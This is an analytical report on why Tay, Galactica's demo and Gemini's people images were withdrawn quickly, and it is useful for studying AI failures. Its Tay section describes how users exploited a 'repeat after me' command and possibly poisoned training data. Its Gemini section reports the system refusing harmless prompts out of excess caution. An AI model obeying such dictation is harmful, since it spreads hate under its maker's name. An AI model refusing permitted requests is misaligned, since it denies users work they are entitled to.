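# Tay, Galactica and Gemini's images of people: why three early AI withdrawals were quick and cheap

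## The three systems and what withdrawing a model means

Tay, Galactica and the image generator in Google's Gemini app are AI systems that their makers released to the public and soon withdrew, wholly or in part. Microsoft stopped Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in March 2016 after about 16 hours. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022, two days after launching it. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. Each company acted after the public found its system producing offensive or false material, and each could stop it without anyone else's help.

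In this report, a withdrawal is any step by a maker that stops the public from using all or part of a released AI system, temporarily or permanently. A pause is a withdrawal that the maker announces as temporary. All three withdrawals began as pauses.

Tay came from Microsoft's research arm and the unit behind its Bing search engine, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). It first tweeted on 23 March 2016. Microsoft wanted to study "conversational understanding", and the bot's official site, quoted by Snopes (2016), said it was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. But anyone on Twitter could write to Tay, and the bot built its later tweets partly from what people wrote. Microsoft was not selling Tay, and on launch day Fortune (2016) grouped it with Xiaoice, an earlier Microsoft chatbot with 15 million conversation partners in China, as research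 projects that might never become products. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. The company's first statement, carried in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, blamed a coordinated effort by some users and said Microsoft was "making adjustments".

Galactica was a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue any text it is given. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues at Meta AI trained it on about 106 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), most of them from scientific papers (*Galactica*, 2022). They meant it to relieve information overload in science by writing literature reviews and lecture notes, suggesting citations, and handling chemical formulas and protein sequences. It was intended for researchers, but Meta opened a web demo to everyone on 15 November 2022. On 17 November the team announced that it had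 "paused the demo for now", in a tweet reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Most reports say the demo lasted three days, counting the 15th, 16th and 17th, though Gizmodo says two. Like Tay, Galactica had no customers. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) a year later that it was "absolutely a research project" and never meant to be a product.

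Gemini's image generator was much closer to an ordinary consumer product. Google added it on 1 February 2024 to a chatbot then called Bard (Android Authority, *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images*, 2024), and renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February (SiliconANGLE, *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies*, 2024). The feature was free and worked in English in most countries. A user typed a description, and a separate Google model, Imagen 2, made the picture. According to Google's launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, millions of people were already using one of the app's side features, a button for checking answers against the web. On 22 February, Google announced that it would pause images of people and "re-release an improved version soon" (Fortune, 2024).

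### Hosted systems and released weights

Tay, Gemini and the Galactica demo were hosted systems. The user of a hosted system sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the maker's computers, and only the output comes back. To withdraw the model, the maker stops answering all requests or certain ones. The change reaches every user at once, and users cannot refuse it. Repairs work the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user, while a developer who has given the model away cannot guarantee that anyone will install the update.

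In that second case, the developer gives away the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Galactica's largest version had 120 billion of them. Weights are stored in files that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer, train it further for another purpose, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor use, limit how often people use the model, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The host can do none of this for a copy that somebody has downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise concludes that a downloaded model is "impossible to retract", and describes some partial remedies. For instance, a developer can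 hide a fingerprint in the weights so that altered versions can be traced to their source, although this does not stop them from running.

Once a maker has released a model's weights, all it can do is stop offering them. Sites that host models can delete the files, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse. It does little against a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. Copies can also spread without the maker's permission. When Meta released Llama, its next language model after Galactica, in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get the weights. About a week later, according to VentureBeat, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

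Galactica falls on both sides of this line, which makes it the most instructive of the three. Taylor and colleagues said in their paper that they would "open source the model", and Pineau recalled that the team put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The pause of 17 November therefore affected only the demo. The team's tweet added that the models were "available for researchers", and *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took this to mean that only researchers who asked could get them. That reading is probably too strict, given how openly Meta had released the model.

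Galactica's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had a widget that let visitors try the model without downloading anything. According to the page's edit history at Hugging Face (2022), a staff member disabled the widget on 18 November, the day after Meta paused its own demo. This removed another way to try the model online but left the weights available for download. In July 2026 Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* still offered them, with 701 downloads in the previous month.

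That is a tiny number by current standards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has over 3 million downloads a month from the same site, and describes that release as "not reversible". Galactica's release was just as irreversible, but it affected about four thousand times fewer people.

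### Five kinds of correction

Switching a system off is the bluntest option a host has after release. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 report by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the options into five kinds.

| Kind of correction | What the developer restricts | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Who may use the model | Blocking particular people or groups; keeping access only for an approved list |
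| Limits on frequency | How much they may use it | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of users, or on the number of applications built on the model |
| Limits on features | What the model can do | Filtering outputs; shortening the text it can take into account; resetting long sessions; ending users' ability to train it further; reducing its autonomy |
| Limits on uses | What they may use it for | Banning high-stakes applications; offering narrower versions for single tasks; cutting off tools such as web browsing |
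| Shutdown | Whether it runs at all | Removing it from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model; barring its return until an independent review approves |

The paper deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps somebody design a pathogen, and aims to give developers options between doing nothing and withdrawing the model completely. Developers can also combine these options. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company discovers that political operatives are using its model to run a destabilization campaign. It brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services.

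Tay belongs in the last row, under removal from the market, the mildest form there. O'Brien and colleagues cite Tay, alongside Galactica, as an existing case of shutdown.

For Galactica I'd put the label on the demo only.

*Deployment corrections* explicitly excludes models with open weights from its framework, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" once people have copies. Meta's only remaining control over Galactica's weights was a licence that forbids commercial use. The licence formally limits how people may use the model, but it binds only those who choose to respect it.

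Gemini's case is a limit on features. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people but left the app and the rest of its image generator running. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) stresses that the app is separate from Google Search, the underlying AI models and the company's other products. The cut was therefore much narrower than Microsoft's or Meta's, although people often list the three together as if the companies had done the same thing. The pause may have done Google little harm partly because it switched off so little.

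### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The EU AI Act separately defines two actions that everyday speech lumps together. Under *Article 3*, "withdrawal" means any measure that aims to prevent a system "in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". Once deployers have a system, "recall" means any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act came after all three cases. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, did not change either definition.

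The distinction is easy to picture with physical goods: a withdrawal keeps the faulty toaster off the shelf, and a recall fetches it back from the kitchen. Hosted AI blurs it. Microsoft was supplying Tay afresh with every reply, so one switch both ended the supply and disabled the use. (Read to the letter, there would have been few deployers to recall it from, since people who chat with a bot for fun do not count.)

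Meta could have withdrawn Galactica's weights in the Act's sense by taking down the files, but it had no means of recalling copies that people had already downloaded. The distinction matters because, under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. A company that has published the weights could comply with the first two requests but could not fully comply with the third.

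In the rest of this report, "withdrawal" has its wider everyday sense, which covers both of the Act's terms and partial steps like Google's.

Releasing AI step by step and learning from what goes wrong is a sensible plan only if a bad step can be undone. Tay, Galactica and Gemini's images of people seem to support that plan, since in each case the maker chose to stop the hosted service. But the systems or features were new, the makers could turn them off themselves, and, as O'Brien and colleagues remark of Tay and Galactica, little else had yet come to depend on them. The question is which of these conditions made withdrawal easy.

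## How each system produced the output that brought it down

Tay, Galactica and Gemini's image feature went wrong in different ways. Tay posted what strangers gave it. Galactica wrote scientific-sounding text, and the demo did not check it against the facts. Gemini applied a reasonable default even to requests where that default did not fit. The companies have explained these faults in differing detail. Meta published a long technical paper on Galactica, and its lead author has since talked fairly candidly about the launch. Google gave a short explanation of Gemini. Microsoft apologised for Tay without naming the weakness that users had exploited, so outsiders have had to reconstruct that failure from screenshots, surviving Twitter threads and posts by the people who caused it.

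### Tay: strangers' words under Microsoft's name

Before launch, Microsoft gave Tay anonymized public data that the team had "modelled, cleaned and filtered" (quoted in Hobson), plus material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. After launch, users supplied more data. Fortune reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. A developer told BuzzFeed on the first day that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets" (quoted in Walker, 2016).

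The team expected abuse. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in the company's apology of 25 March that it had built in "a lot of filtering" and run user studies before the launch. If a user brought up Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, Tay gave a stock reply condemning it. It also had safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. The filtering worked on topics the team had foreseen, but most of the damage came through a command that had nothing to do with topics.

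The best timeline is in Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. A thread about Tay opened on 4chan at 11:00 on 23 March. For almost six hours its readers baited the bot more or less at random, which got some laughs but did little harm. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay obeyed the words "repeat after me". Within five minutes, somebody had posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

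Users needed no skill to make Tay post something offensive. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, and it then posted whatever vile line the user typed next under its own name. The user took a screenshot of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have written the line unprompted. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examined tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the offensive ones. The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 tweets, was more cautious, reporting that "many" of the nastiest were copies but that some of the stranger ones were unprompted.

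The exceptions are few but hard to dismiss. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which Tay was asked whether the Holocaust had happened and answered "It was made up", with a clapping emoji. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, describes a user who told Tay that Jews had "prolly" carried out the 9/11 attacks. Tay soon tweeted the same claim as fact.

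People have explained Tay's output in three ways, often without distinguishing them. Tay may have repeated users' words on command, stored their phrases and reused them later, or changed how it chose words as it learned during the day.

Echoing fully explains the dictated tweets, and it requires no AI. In a follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced the command to ALICE, an open-source chatbot with hand-written rules that was popular in the 1990s. ALICE's rule set contains a "repeat after me" function, and Thomas suspected that Microsoft had borrowed the rules and forgotten to remove that one. If so, the failure was ordinary poor software testing. This is a good guess, but Thomas had no access to Tay's code to confirm it. An anonymous commenter on the blog who claimed to have worked on Tay called it a search engine with no AI in it,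 but nobody can check that either. Echoing also can't explain Tay's answer about the Holocaust, because that user had only asked a question.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, favoured the explanation that Tay reused users' words. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he described its method as "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" and objected to calling this learning. On this account, Tay would store a phrase typed by one user and later repeat all or part of it to another. The 9/11 tweet fits this well, since the wording changed and the hedge disappeared. But so many trolls were typing the same slogans that another user could have dictated the blunter version. The reply about Gervais also looks like reassembly, though Thomas pointed out that a program drawing on any large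 body of text could have strung those words together. The launch data may also have contained offensive material; at least one commentator at the time argued that Tay was toxic before it interacted with any users.

The explanation that Tay learned from its users has the most official backing. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of such attacks that the company had compiled with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users coordinated to poison that data until Tay generated more and more reprehensible material. MITRE's later version, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, adds that users poisoned the data through "repeat after me", and that Tay then used the language unprompted with innocent people.

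That would be much worse than an echo, since it would mean that Tay had become offensive to people who had done nothing to provoke it. Microsoft was in a position to know whether this had happened. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that the company drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue. Yet the entry cites only Microsoft's apology and an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and contains no logs or examples. Thomas had started with the same theory, but looked for dictated text that resurfaced later, found none, and withdrew the claim within hours. The search was limited because Microsoft was already deleting tweets.

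This sort of learning is possible. Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after it went live because of one hateful user, and the problem was only partly fixed months later. But trolls baited Tay for nearly six hours with little effect before somebody found the command. If ordinary conversation could have changed Tay that fast, they should have noticed before 16:50. Echoing probably produced most of the worst tweets, and reuse or bad launch data probably produced a few. Nobody appears to have shown that Tay's behaviour shifted through learning.

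Microsoft could settle the matter but has disclosed very little. In a statement emailed that day and quoted by Snopes, it said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which hints at learning. A spokesperson told eWeek, for *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like the command. In his apology, Lee admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not describe the attack. Microsoft researchers later published a detailed design of Xiaoice, the older Chinese chatbot. Tay followed Xiaoice and resembled it, but there is little public information about which parts they shared, so the paper is weak evidence of how Tay worked.

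The repair depended on how Tay produced its output. If Tay only repeated what users wrote, Microsoft could have deleted one rule and switched it back on. If users' text had got into its store of phrases or its training data, the team would have had to find and remove that text, or restore a copy from before the launch.

Whether Tay was echoing a user, reusing a phrase or repeating a slur it had learned matters less for deciding which check failed. Hammond listed the obvious fixes: giving Tay a list of terms to avoid, stopping it from learning from any single user, keeping newly learned material out of its public tweets, or having a person moderate its posts. A human moderator would have caught all three kinds of output. Microsoft had put its effort into topics it could foresee, and had almost no checks to keep a stranger's words from being posted publicly under the company's name.

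### Galactica: the form of a paper without the facts

Galactica's training data contained little or no trolling. Taylor and colleagues selected the text carefully to test whether a small, clean collection could compete with the huge, messy ones used to train other language models. About 48 million scientific papers and similar texts supplied 83% of the tokens. Code made up about 7%, reference works 6.5%, databases of facts 2%, and filtered text from the general web only 1%. The team trained five models, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion weights, making a little over four passes through the collection.

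The results were good for 2022. These are the scores of the largest model:

| Test | Galactica | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out an equation, given its name (434 equations) | 68.2% | 49.0% (OpenAI's GPT-3) |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MMLU) | 41.3% | 35.7% (DeepMind's Chinchilla) |
| Harder mathematics problems (MATH) | 20.4% | 8.8% (Google's PaLM) |
| Questions on biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 77.6% | 72.2% (previous best) |
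| Naming the paper cited at a given point in a text | 36.6% | 8.2% (best search tool tested) |
| Truthful answers to 817 general questions (TruthfulQA) | 26% | 21% (Meta's OPT) |

Galactica beat the comparison in every row. It also scored better than GPT-3 and OPT on most measures of stereotyping and produced less toxic text. But its results in the last two rows were still poor for somebody who wanted to use the model. Nearly two times in three, Galactica named a different work from the one a paper cited at a given point, which is about six misses in an article with ten references. A miss could still be a real paper, and even a suitable one. Taylor and colleagues admitted that absolute performance on truthfulness was "still low". They concluded that, because their data was so clean, bad data could not be the only reason language models struggle with this test.

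The main reason is that Galactica was nearly a pure base model, which is a language model trained only to continue text, before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests. The team had mixed some sample questions and tasks into the data, 0.3% of the total, but gave the model no instruction training afterwards. Given a stretch of text, it computed a probability for every possible next token, picked one, added it to the text and started again, without looking anything up.

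References worked the same way. The team put markers around every citation in the training data, with the cited paper's title and an author's surname between them. To get a reference, a user or the model itself wrote the opening marker, and the model continued with whatever title was likely to come next. The team also tried code numbers in place of titles. Titles gave more correct citations but made the smaller models more prone to invent them.

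In one example from the paper where this went well, the prompt was a passage from a 2015 statistics paper about a way of approximating integrals. The passage first cited an article by Bach, "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions". It later said that methods abbreviated as FW and FWLS converge faster than random sampling, and the prompt ended just after the opening citation marker that followed. Galactica continued with "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms", and again gave the author as Bach.

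That paper exists, and it fits the passage because FW stands for Frank–Wolfe, another name for the conditional gradient method. But the context had already made much of the answer likely, since it contained Bach's name and the first four words of the title. A reference to a paper that Bach never wrote, "On the Equivalence between" two other terms from the same field, would have come from the same process and looked just as convincing. The real title was more probable than the alternatives because it had appeared in the training data, perhaps many times. On a topic with few papers, or none, no real title has this advantage. The model still has to put something after the marker, and the most likely output is a well-formed title with a plausible surname.

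Galactica produced whole false articles in the same way. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, recalled in a conversation with lead author Ross Taylor that the model wrote poems well, but only if the user phrased the request as a heading, as if starting a document. One visitor to the demo asked for a theorem on finding a girlfriend, and Taylor found the result hilarious. The training data held millions of documents in which a heading is followed by a confident treatment of its subject, and very few in which the text says that the subject does not exist. The model therefore wrote just as confidently under a nonsensical heading. Training mostly on scientific papers probably made this worse in one respect, because it taught the model to write everything, true or false, in the style of a scientific paper.

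Taylor told Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had also raised the demo's "temperature" to 0.7 to improve its prose, which made its citations less accurate. Temperature controls how far the program departs from the most likely next token. At temperature T, the program raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Near zero it always takes the top candidate, and at one it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

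Suppose the model gives the right title a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong titles 5%. At a temperature near zero, the program picks the right title every time. At 0.7, it does so about 73% of the time, and gets all ten references in an article right only about 4% of the time. Real titles are also many tokens long, and the program draws each token separately, so it can start on one title and drift into another. Taylor's word for the result was "hallucitate". Taylor thinks people wrongly concluded that generated citations could not work, when the fault was largely in how the demo had set them up. This is only partly convincing, because a lower temperature would have helped only where the model's top choice was right.

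Taylor's fullest explanation of why Meta released Galactica to everyone is a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced a year after the launch. Taylor wrote that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth as many as other such teams had. They were "overstretched and lost situational awareness", and released "a base model without checks". They knew what critics might say but lost sight of the obvious under the workload. They had assumed that if they shared the model "warts and all", with four disclaimers about hallucinations on the demo, people would approach it in good faith and see what it could do. They also wanted to learn what scientists would ask, because the questions would be useful for later training. Journalists asked about other things, which Taylor called a "free goal".

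"Without checks" is a little too harsh, because Taylor told Lambert that the demo had a list of blocked words. He said the list also blocked harmless uses, which offended people. A word list would not have caught invented references anyway, since they contain no bad words.

Taylor's account is also in tension with Meta's later claim that Galactica was purely a research project. Taylor said the team had an agreement to put the model into Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, where it would suggest citations as people wrote. But Joelle Pineau said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* that nobody was meant to write papers with it, and that people had brought "a product expectation" to a research demo. She regretted that Meta had released it without a guide to responsible use. Taylor and Pineau can both be sincere, since the demo was research and a product was planned,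 but people who expected help with writing papers were mostly right about the team's ambitions.

Galactica lacked a check that its own team had identified. Taylor and colleagues wrote that language models need a layer that verifies whether their output is correct, called it "critical for production applications", and listed it as future work. They had also measured and published how often the model's citations were wrong. Unlike Microsoft, which had overlooked the flaw in Tay, Meta's researchers knew about the problem and relied on four disclaimers to address it.

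Taylor doubts that a better model or training on human ratings of its answers would have changed the outcome. ChatGPT had such training and still invented references when it came out two weeks later, so the doubt seems fair as far as the errors go.

### Gemini: a default that lacked exceptions

Google had added safeguards around the chat app and Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures, to prevent known faults of earlier image generators. Raghavan lists violent pictures, sexually explicit ones and depictions of real people. Another fault was a lack of variety. If most of the doctors in a model's training pictures are white men, the model may draw a white man almost every time someone asks for "a doctor". So Google tuned the feature to show a range of people.

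Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people, which is right for many requests. Raghavan's examples are football players and someone walking a dog, where the user has not specified what anybody looks like and people all over the world use the product. But the tuning, he wrote, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He named requests for "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog", and for people in particular cultural or historical settings. The people shown for these requests should vary only in ways that fit the request.

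When a user asks for a white veterinarian, the app sends a description to the image model. The description contains nothing that the safeguards against violence and sex are meant to block. The tuning for variety makes the model more likely to show vets of different ethnicities, but the word "white" should override it. If it doesn't, some or all of the pictures won't match the request. Or the model might refuse the request entirely. Raghavan admitted that "over time" it became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some prompts because it wrongly treated harmless ones as sensitive. A request that mentions a person's race is an obvious candidate for that mistake.

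A request for German soldiers in 1943 is the sort of prompt that led to some of the best-known pictures from the affair, which showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google could have fixed the veterinarian case with a simple exception ("leave the appearance alone if the user mentions ethnicity"), but that would not catch this request, which doesn't mention race. The system would have to use historical information about the German army to work out that the range of plausible appearances is narrow. The alternative was a cruder measure, such as not drawing people at all.

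In Google's explanation, Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean edited prompts, further training of the image model, or both. A popular theory at the time was that the chat app secretly added words such as "diverse" or the names of ethnic groups to users' prompts before passing them to Imagen 2. This is plausible and simple to build. It would also explain the soldiers, since the images would match a prompt such as "diverse German soldiers, 1943". Some users asked Gemini how it had altered their prompts and posted its answers, but these are weak evidence because a chatbot can make up an account of its own workings.

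The pictures don't show whether a word was added to the prompt or the model was retrained either, because both would put the wrong people in the uniform. Only the text that reached Imagen 2 would distinguish the two explanations, and users did not see it. Hidden rewriting therefore remains a reasonable guess about Gemini, though many people have repeated it as fact.

It also explains only half of what Raghavan describes. Adding words to a prompt does not make a system refuse it, or refuse more prompts as time goes on. Either the chat model's training or the filters around it must also have changed. Raghavan doesn't say which, or whether "over time" means the three weeks after launch or the months of development before it. Depending on which period he means, Google either made the feature worse while the public was using it or launched it with the refusals already present, which its testers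 had missed or put up with.

Google had guarded against faults that had embarrassed other companies, and by Raghavan's account those guards were not what went wrong. Google evidently lacked, or ignored, a set of test prompts for which the images should not show a varied range of people, such as requests for a Viking, a pope or members of a named ethnic group. A tester with twenty such prompts could have found the problem in an afternoon. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back, which suggests that Google had also concluded that its earlier testing was inadequate.

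### Faults that showed in a single output

A single output was enough to reveal each of the three faults. One tweet showed that Tay was posting hate, and one historically inaccurate picture of a soldier showed the fault in Gemini. One reference to a paper that didn't exist showed that Galactica made things up, though noticing it took a search or a reader who knew the field. Nobody needed statistics or access to the systems' internal workings.

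Faults that show in a single output are less common than they may seem, and two of these systems also had others that only appeared across many outputs. Taylor and colleagues found that Galactica tended to cite papers that were already popular, though less so in the larger models. If scientists had used it widely, it could have made famous papers more famous at the expense of the rest, which worried Taylor because of the plan for Overleaf. No single reference could have revealed this bias, so the team had to compare the model's citations with the real ones across 1,869 passages.

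Google set out to stop Gemini from drawing the same sort of person almost every time. That fault can't be seen in a single picture, such as one of a white doctor. It takes dozens of pictures to show that other sorts of people are missing, and people can then argue about what the right mix would be. Google's remedy replaced that fault with one that any user could prove with a screenshot.

A single output was much poorer evidence of the cause of a failure than of the failure itself. The screenshots of Tay were genuine and showed text that Microsoft could not leave up, but they left out the line in which the user had told Tay what to say.

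## From the first complaints to the switch-off

How long each system stayed online depended on how soon people noticed the fault and how soon the company acted once they complained. The time from launch to withdrawal shows how long the public was exposed to the fault, while the time from the first wide complaint shows how fast the company moved. Gemini's images of people stayed available for a relatively long time after launch, but Google withdrew them fairly quickly once complaints spread.

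| System | Launch | First wide complaint | Withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal | Complaint to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Wednesday 23 March 2016, before 11:00 | After 16:50 the same day | By about 03:00 on Thursday | About 16 hours | About 10 hours at most |
| Galactica's demo | Tuesday 15 November 2022 | Within hours of launch; well-known critics by the 17th | Early on Thursday 17 November | About 2 days | Less than 2 days |
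| Gemini's images of people | Thursday 1 February 2024 | The week of 18 February | Thursday 22 February | 21 days | About 4 days at most |

The last column is approximate, because complaints spread gradually and nobody recorded when they became general.

### Tay

In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that the attack came within 24 hours of the launch but gave no exact times. Russell Thomas's timeline shows that Tay was already online when the 4chan thread about it opened at 11:00, so a switch-off 16 hours after launch can't have come much later than 03:00 the next day. Users discovered the "repeat after me" command at about 16:50. Microsoft therefore took at most about ten hours to switch Tay off after that discovery, and less time after people outside 4chan began to object.

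Tay was very hard to supervise. It posted more than 96,000 tweets in its 16 hours online, or about 100 a minute. If each tweet took five seconds to read, checking them all would have taken eight or nine people reading without a break.

Before it switched Tay off, Microsoft tried deleting the worst tweets while Tay went on posting. Staff may also have started to edit what Tay wrote. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected this because Tay had sent several people almost the same sentence condemning Gamergate and declaring all genders equal. This is weak evidence, because Tay's stock reply about Gamergate would also have been almost the same each time. Some users were convinced anyway and protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

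Deleting tweets could not solve the problem while anybody could make Tay post a new one in seconds. Tay had stopped tweeting by Thursday morning. By 11:07 that day, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) had reported that the bot had denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer, and that Microsoft was working on a fix. On Friday, Lee apologized and took "full responsibility" on the company's behalf, but he did not say who had ordered Tay stopped. He said Tay would return only once Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious users.

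### Galactica

The team that built Galactica also ran Papers with Code, a website that matches research papers with their code. Meta had bought the site in 2019. The team announced the model on Twitter on 15 November and invited people to try it and download the weights. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the same day that a user could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

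Complaints began within hours, according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*. One user asked about linguistic prejudice and got an article claiming that Black people have no language of their own. On 16 November the researcher Dan Elton criticised the project in a post, saying that scientists were overwhelmed by papers and Meta had responded by building a machine to produce unlimited plausible text with serious mistakes in it.

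On the 17th, The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) collected the reactions, which by then included criticism from several well-known academics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of this kind of AI, had asked the model for an encyclopedia entry on himself and judged 85% of it false. He predicted a "gigantic increase" in misinformation if nobody stopped the model. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea, because a language model has information only about which words tend to go together.

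Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, made the most detailed case against Galactica. He had asked it about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased, though it sounded authoritative. He expected such text to get into real submissions, where researchers would be cited for papers they had never written, and later authors to copy those citations. He didn't think a warning on the website would prevent this.

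Other people complained that Galactica returned nothing on some topics. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The team's list of blocked words was presumably responsible. The demo still produced a wiki entry on the benefits of being white when the journalist Tristan Greene tried it.

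Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. It seems to have done so before explaining why, because The Decoder's original article that day describes the demo as disabled and Meta as silent. In its tweet, the team thanked people for their feedback but gave no reason for the pause. LeCun's tweet was less gracious: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

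### Gemini

Google's feature ran for nearly three weeks before complaints about its pictures spread on X (formerly Twitter) in the week of 18 February. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* credits Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, with pointing out that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men.

On Wednesday 21 February Google's communications team admitted on X that the feature was "missing the mark", but added that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing. The criticism continued, and Google announced the pause on Thursday morning, about a day after the admission and at most four days after complaints became widespread. Raghavan gave his explanation on Friday.

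The following week Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the bias in some responses was "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch procedures and more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave before its public release, according to a story from the US broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public (2024). Raghavan wrote only that "we" had decided on the pause, so it isn't clear how far up the company the decision went.

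Almost three weeks passed before anybody made a fuss, probably in part because Gemini's pictures appeared in a private chat, where only the user could see them. Most requests would not have exposed the fault either, because a range of people suited them. To expose it, a user had to ask for a historical scene or a particular ethnic group, recognise that the result was wrong, and care enough to post it. Raghavan's account can also be read as saying that the refusals grew more frequent after the launch, in which case there was less to notice at first.

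The fault therefore went unnoticed for most of the 21 days. Once people were complaining loudly, Google took perhaps a couple of days longer than Meta to act.

### Why outsiders found the faults so soon

Anyone on Twitter could read Tay's mistakes as soon as it posted them, and reporters could search its whole output afterwards. Galactica and Gemini replied privately, but a user could share a paragraph or a picture with one screenshot, and readers could see what was wrong without knowing anything about AI.

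Galactica was a partial exception, since few of its errors were as obvious as its article on the history of bears in space, which MIT Technology Review mentioned in a passage quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (Gelman, 2022). The scientists caught the subtler errors by asking about their own fields, and in Marcus's case about his own life. Together, a few dozen academics on Twitter could check more subjects than any eight-person team at Meta.

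Nobody paid these people. In *Meta takes new AI system offline*, Greene (2022) describes getting Galactica to produce research papers on the benefits of suicide and antisemitism, and incorrect instructions for making napalm in a bathtub. It also recommended eating crushed glass to lose weight, on the grounds that the body needs "dietary silicon". Silicon in the diet is a real subject of research, and Greene worried that a few true facts could make the advice look respectable.

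The testers also had strong motives. The 4chan users wanted to make Tay look bad for fun, the scientists thought their profession was under threat, and many of the people posting Gemini's pictures believed technology companies were biased against them. A company's own testers are seldom so eager for the product to fail, and they tend to try things they have already thought of. Lee wrote that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay specifically to make talking to it a positive experience, which was almost the opposite of the 4chan users' aim.

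Microsoft and Meta had invited at least some of this. Lee had wanted a "massive group of users" because Tay was supposed to improve by talking to them. Meta's team had wanted to see scientists' prompts. Ross Taylor told Lambert that the team knew the demo might be premature but released it because they were competing with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI and did not want to come second. In hindsight, he thought they had taken "a lot more risk than we should have done".

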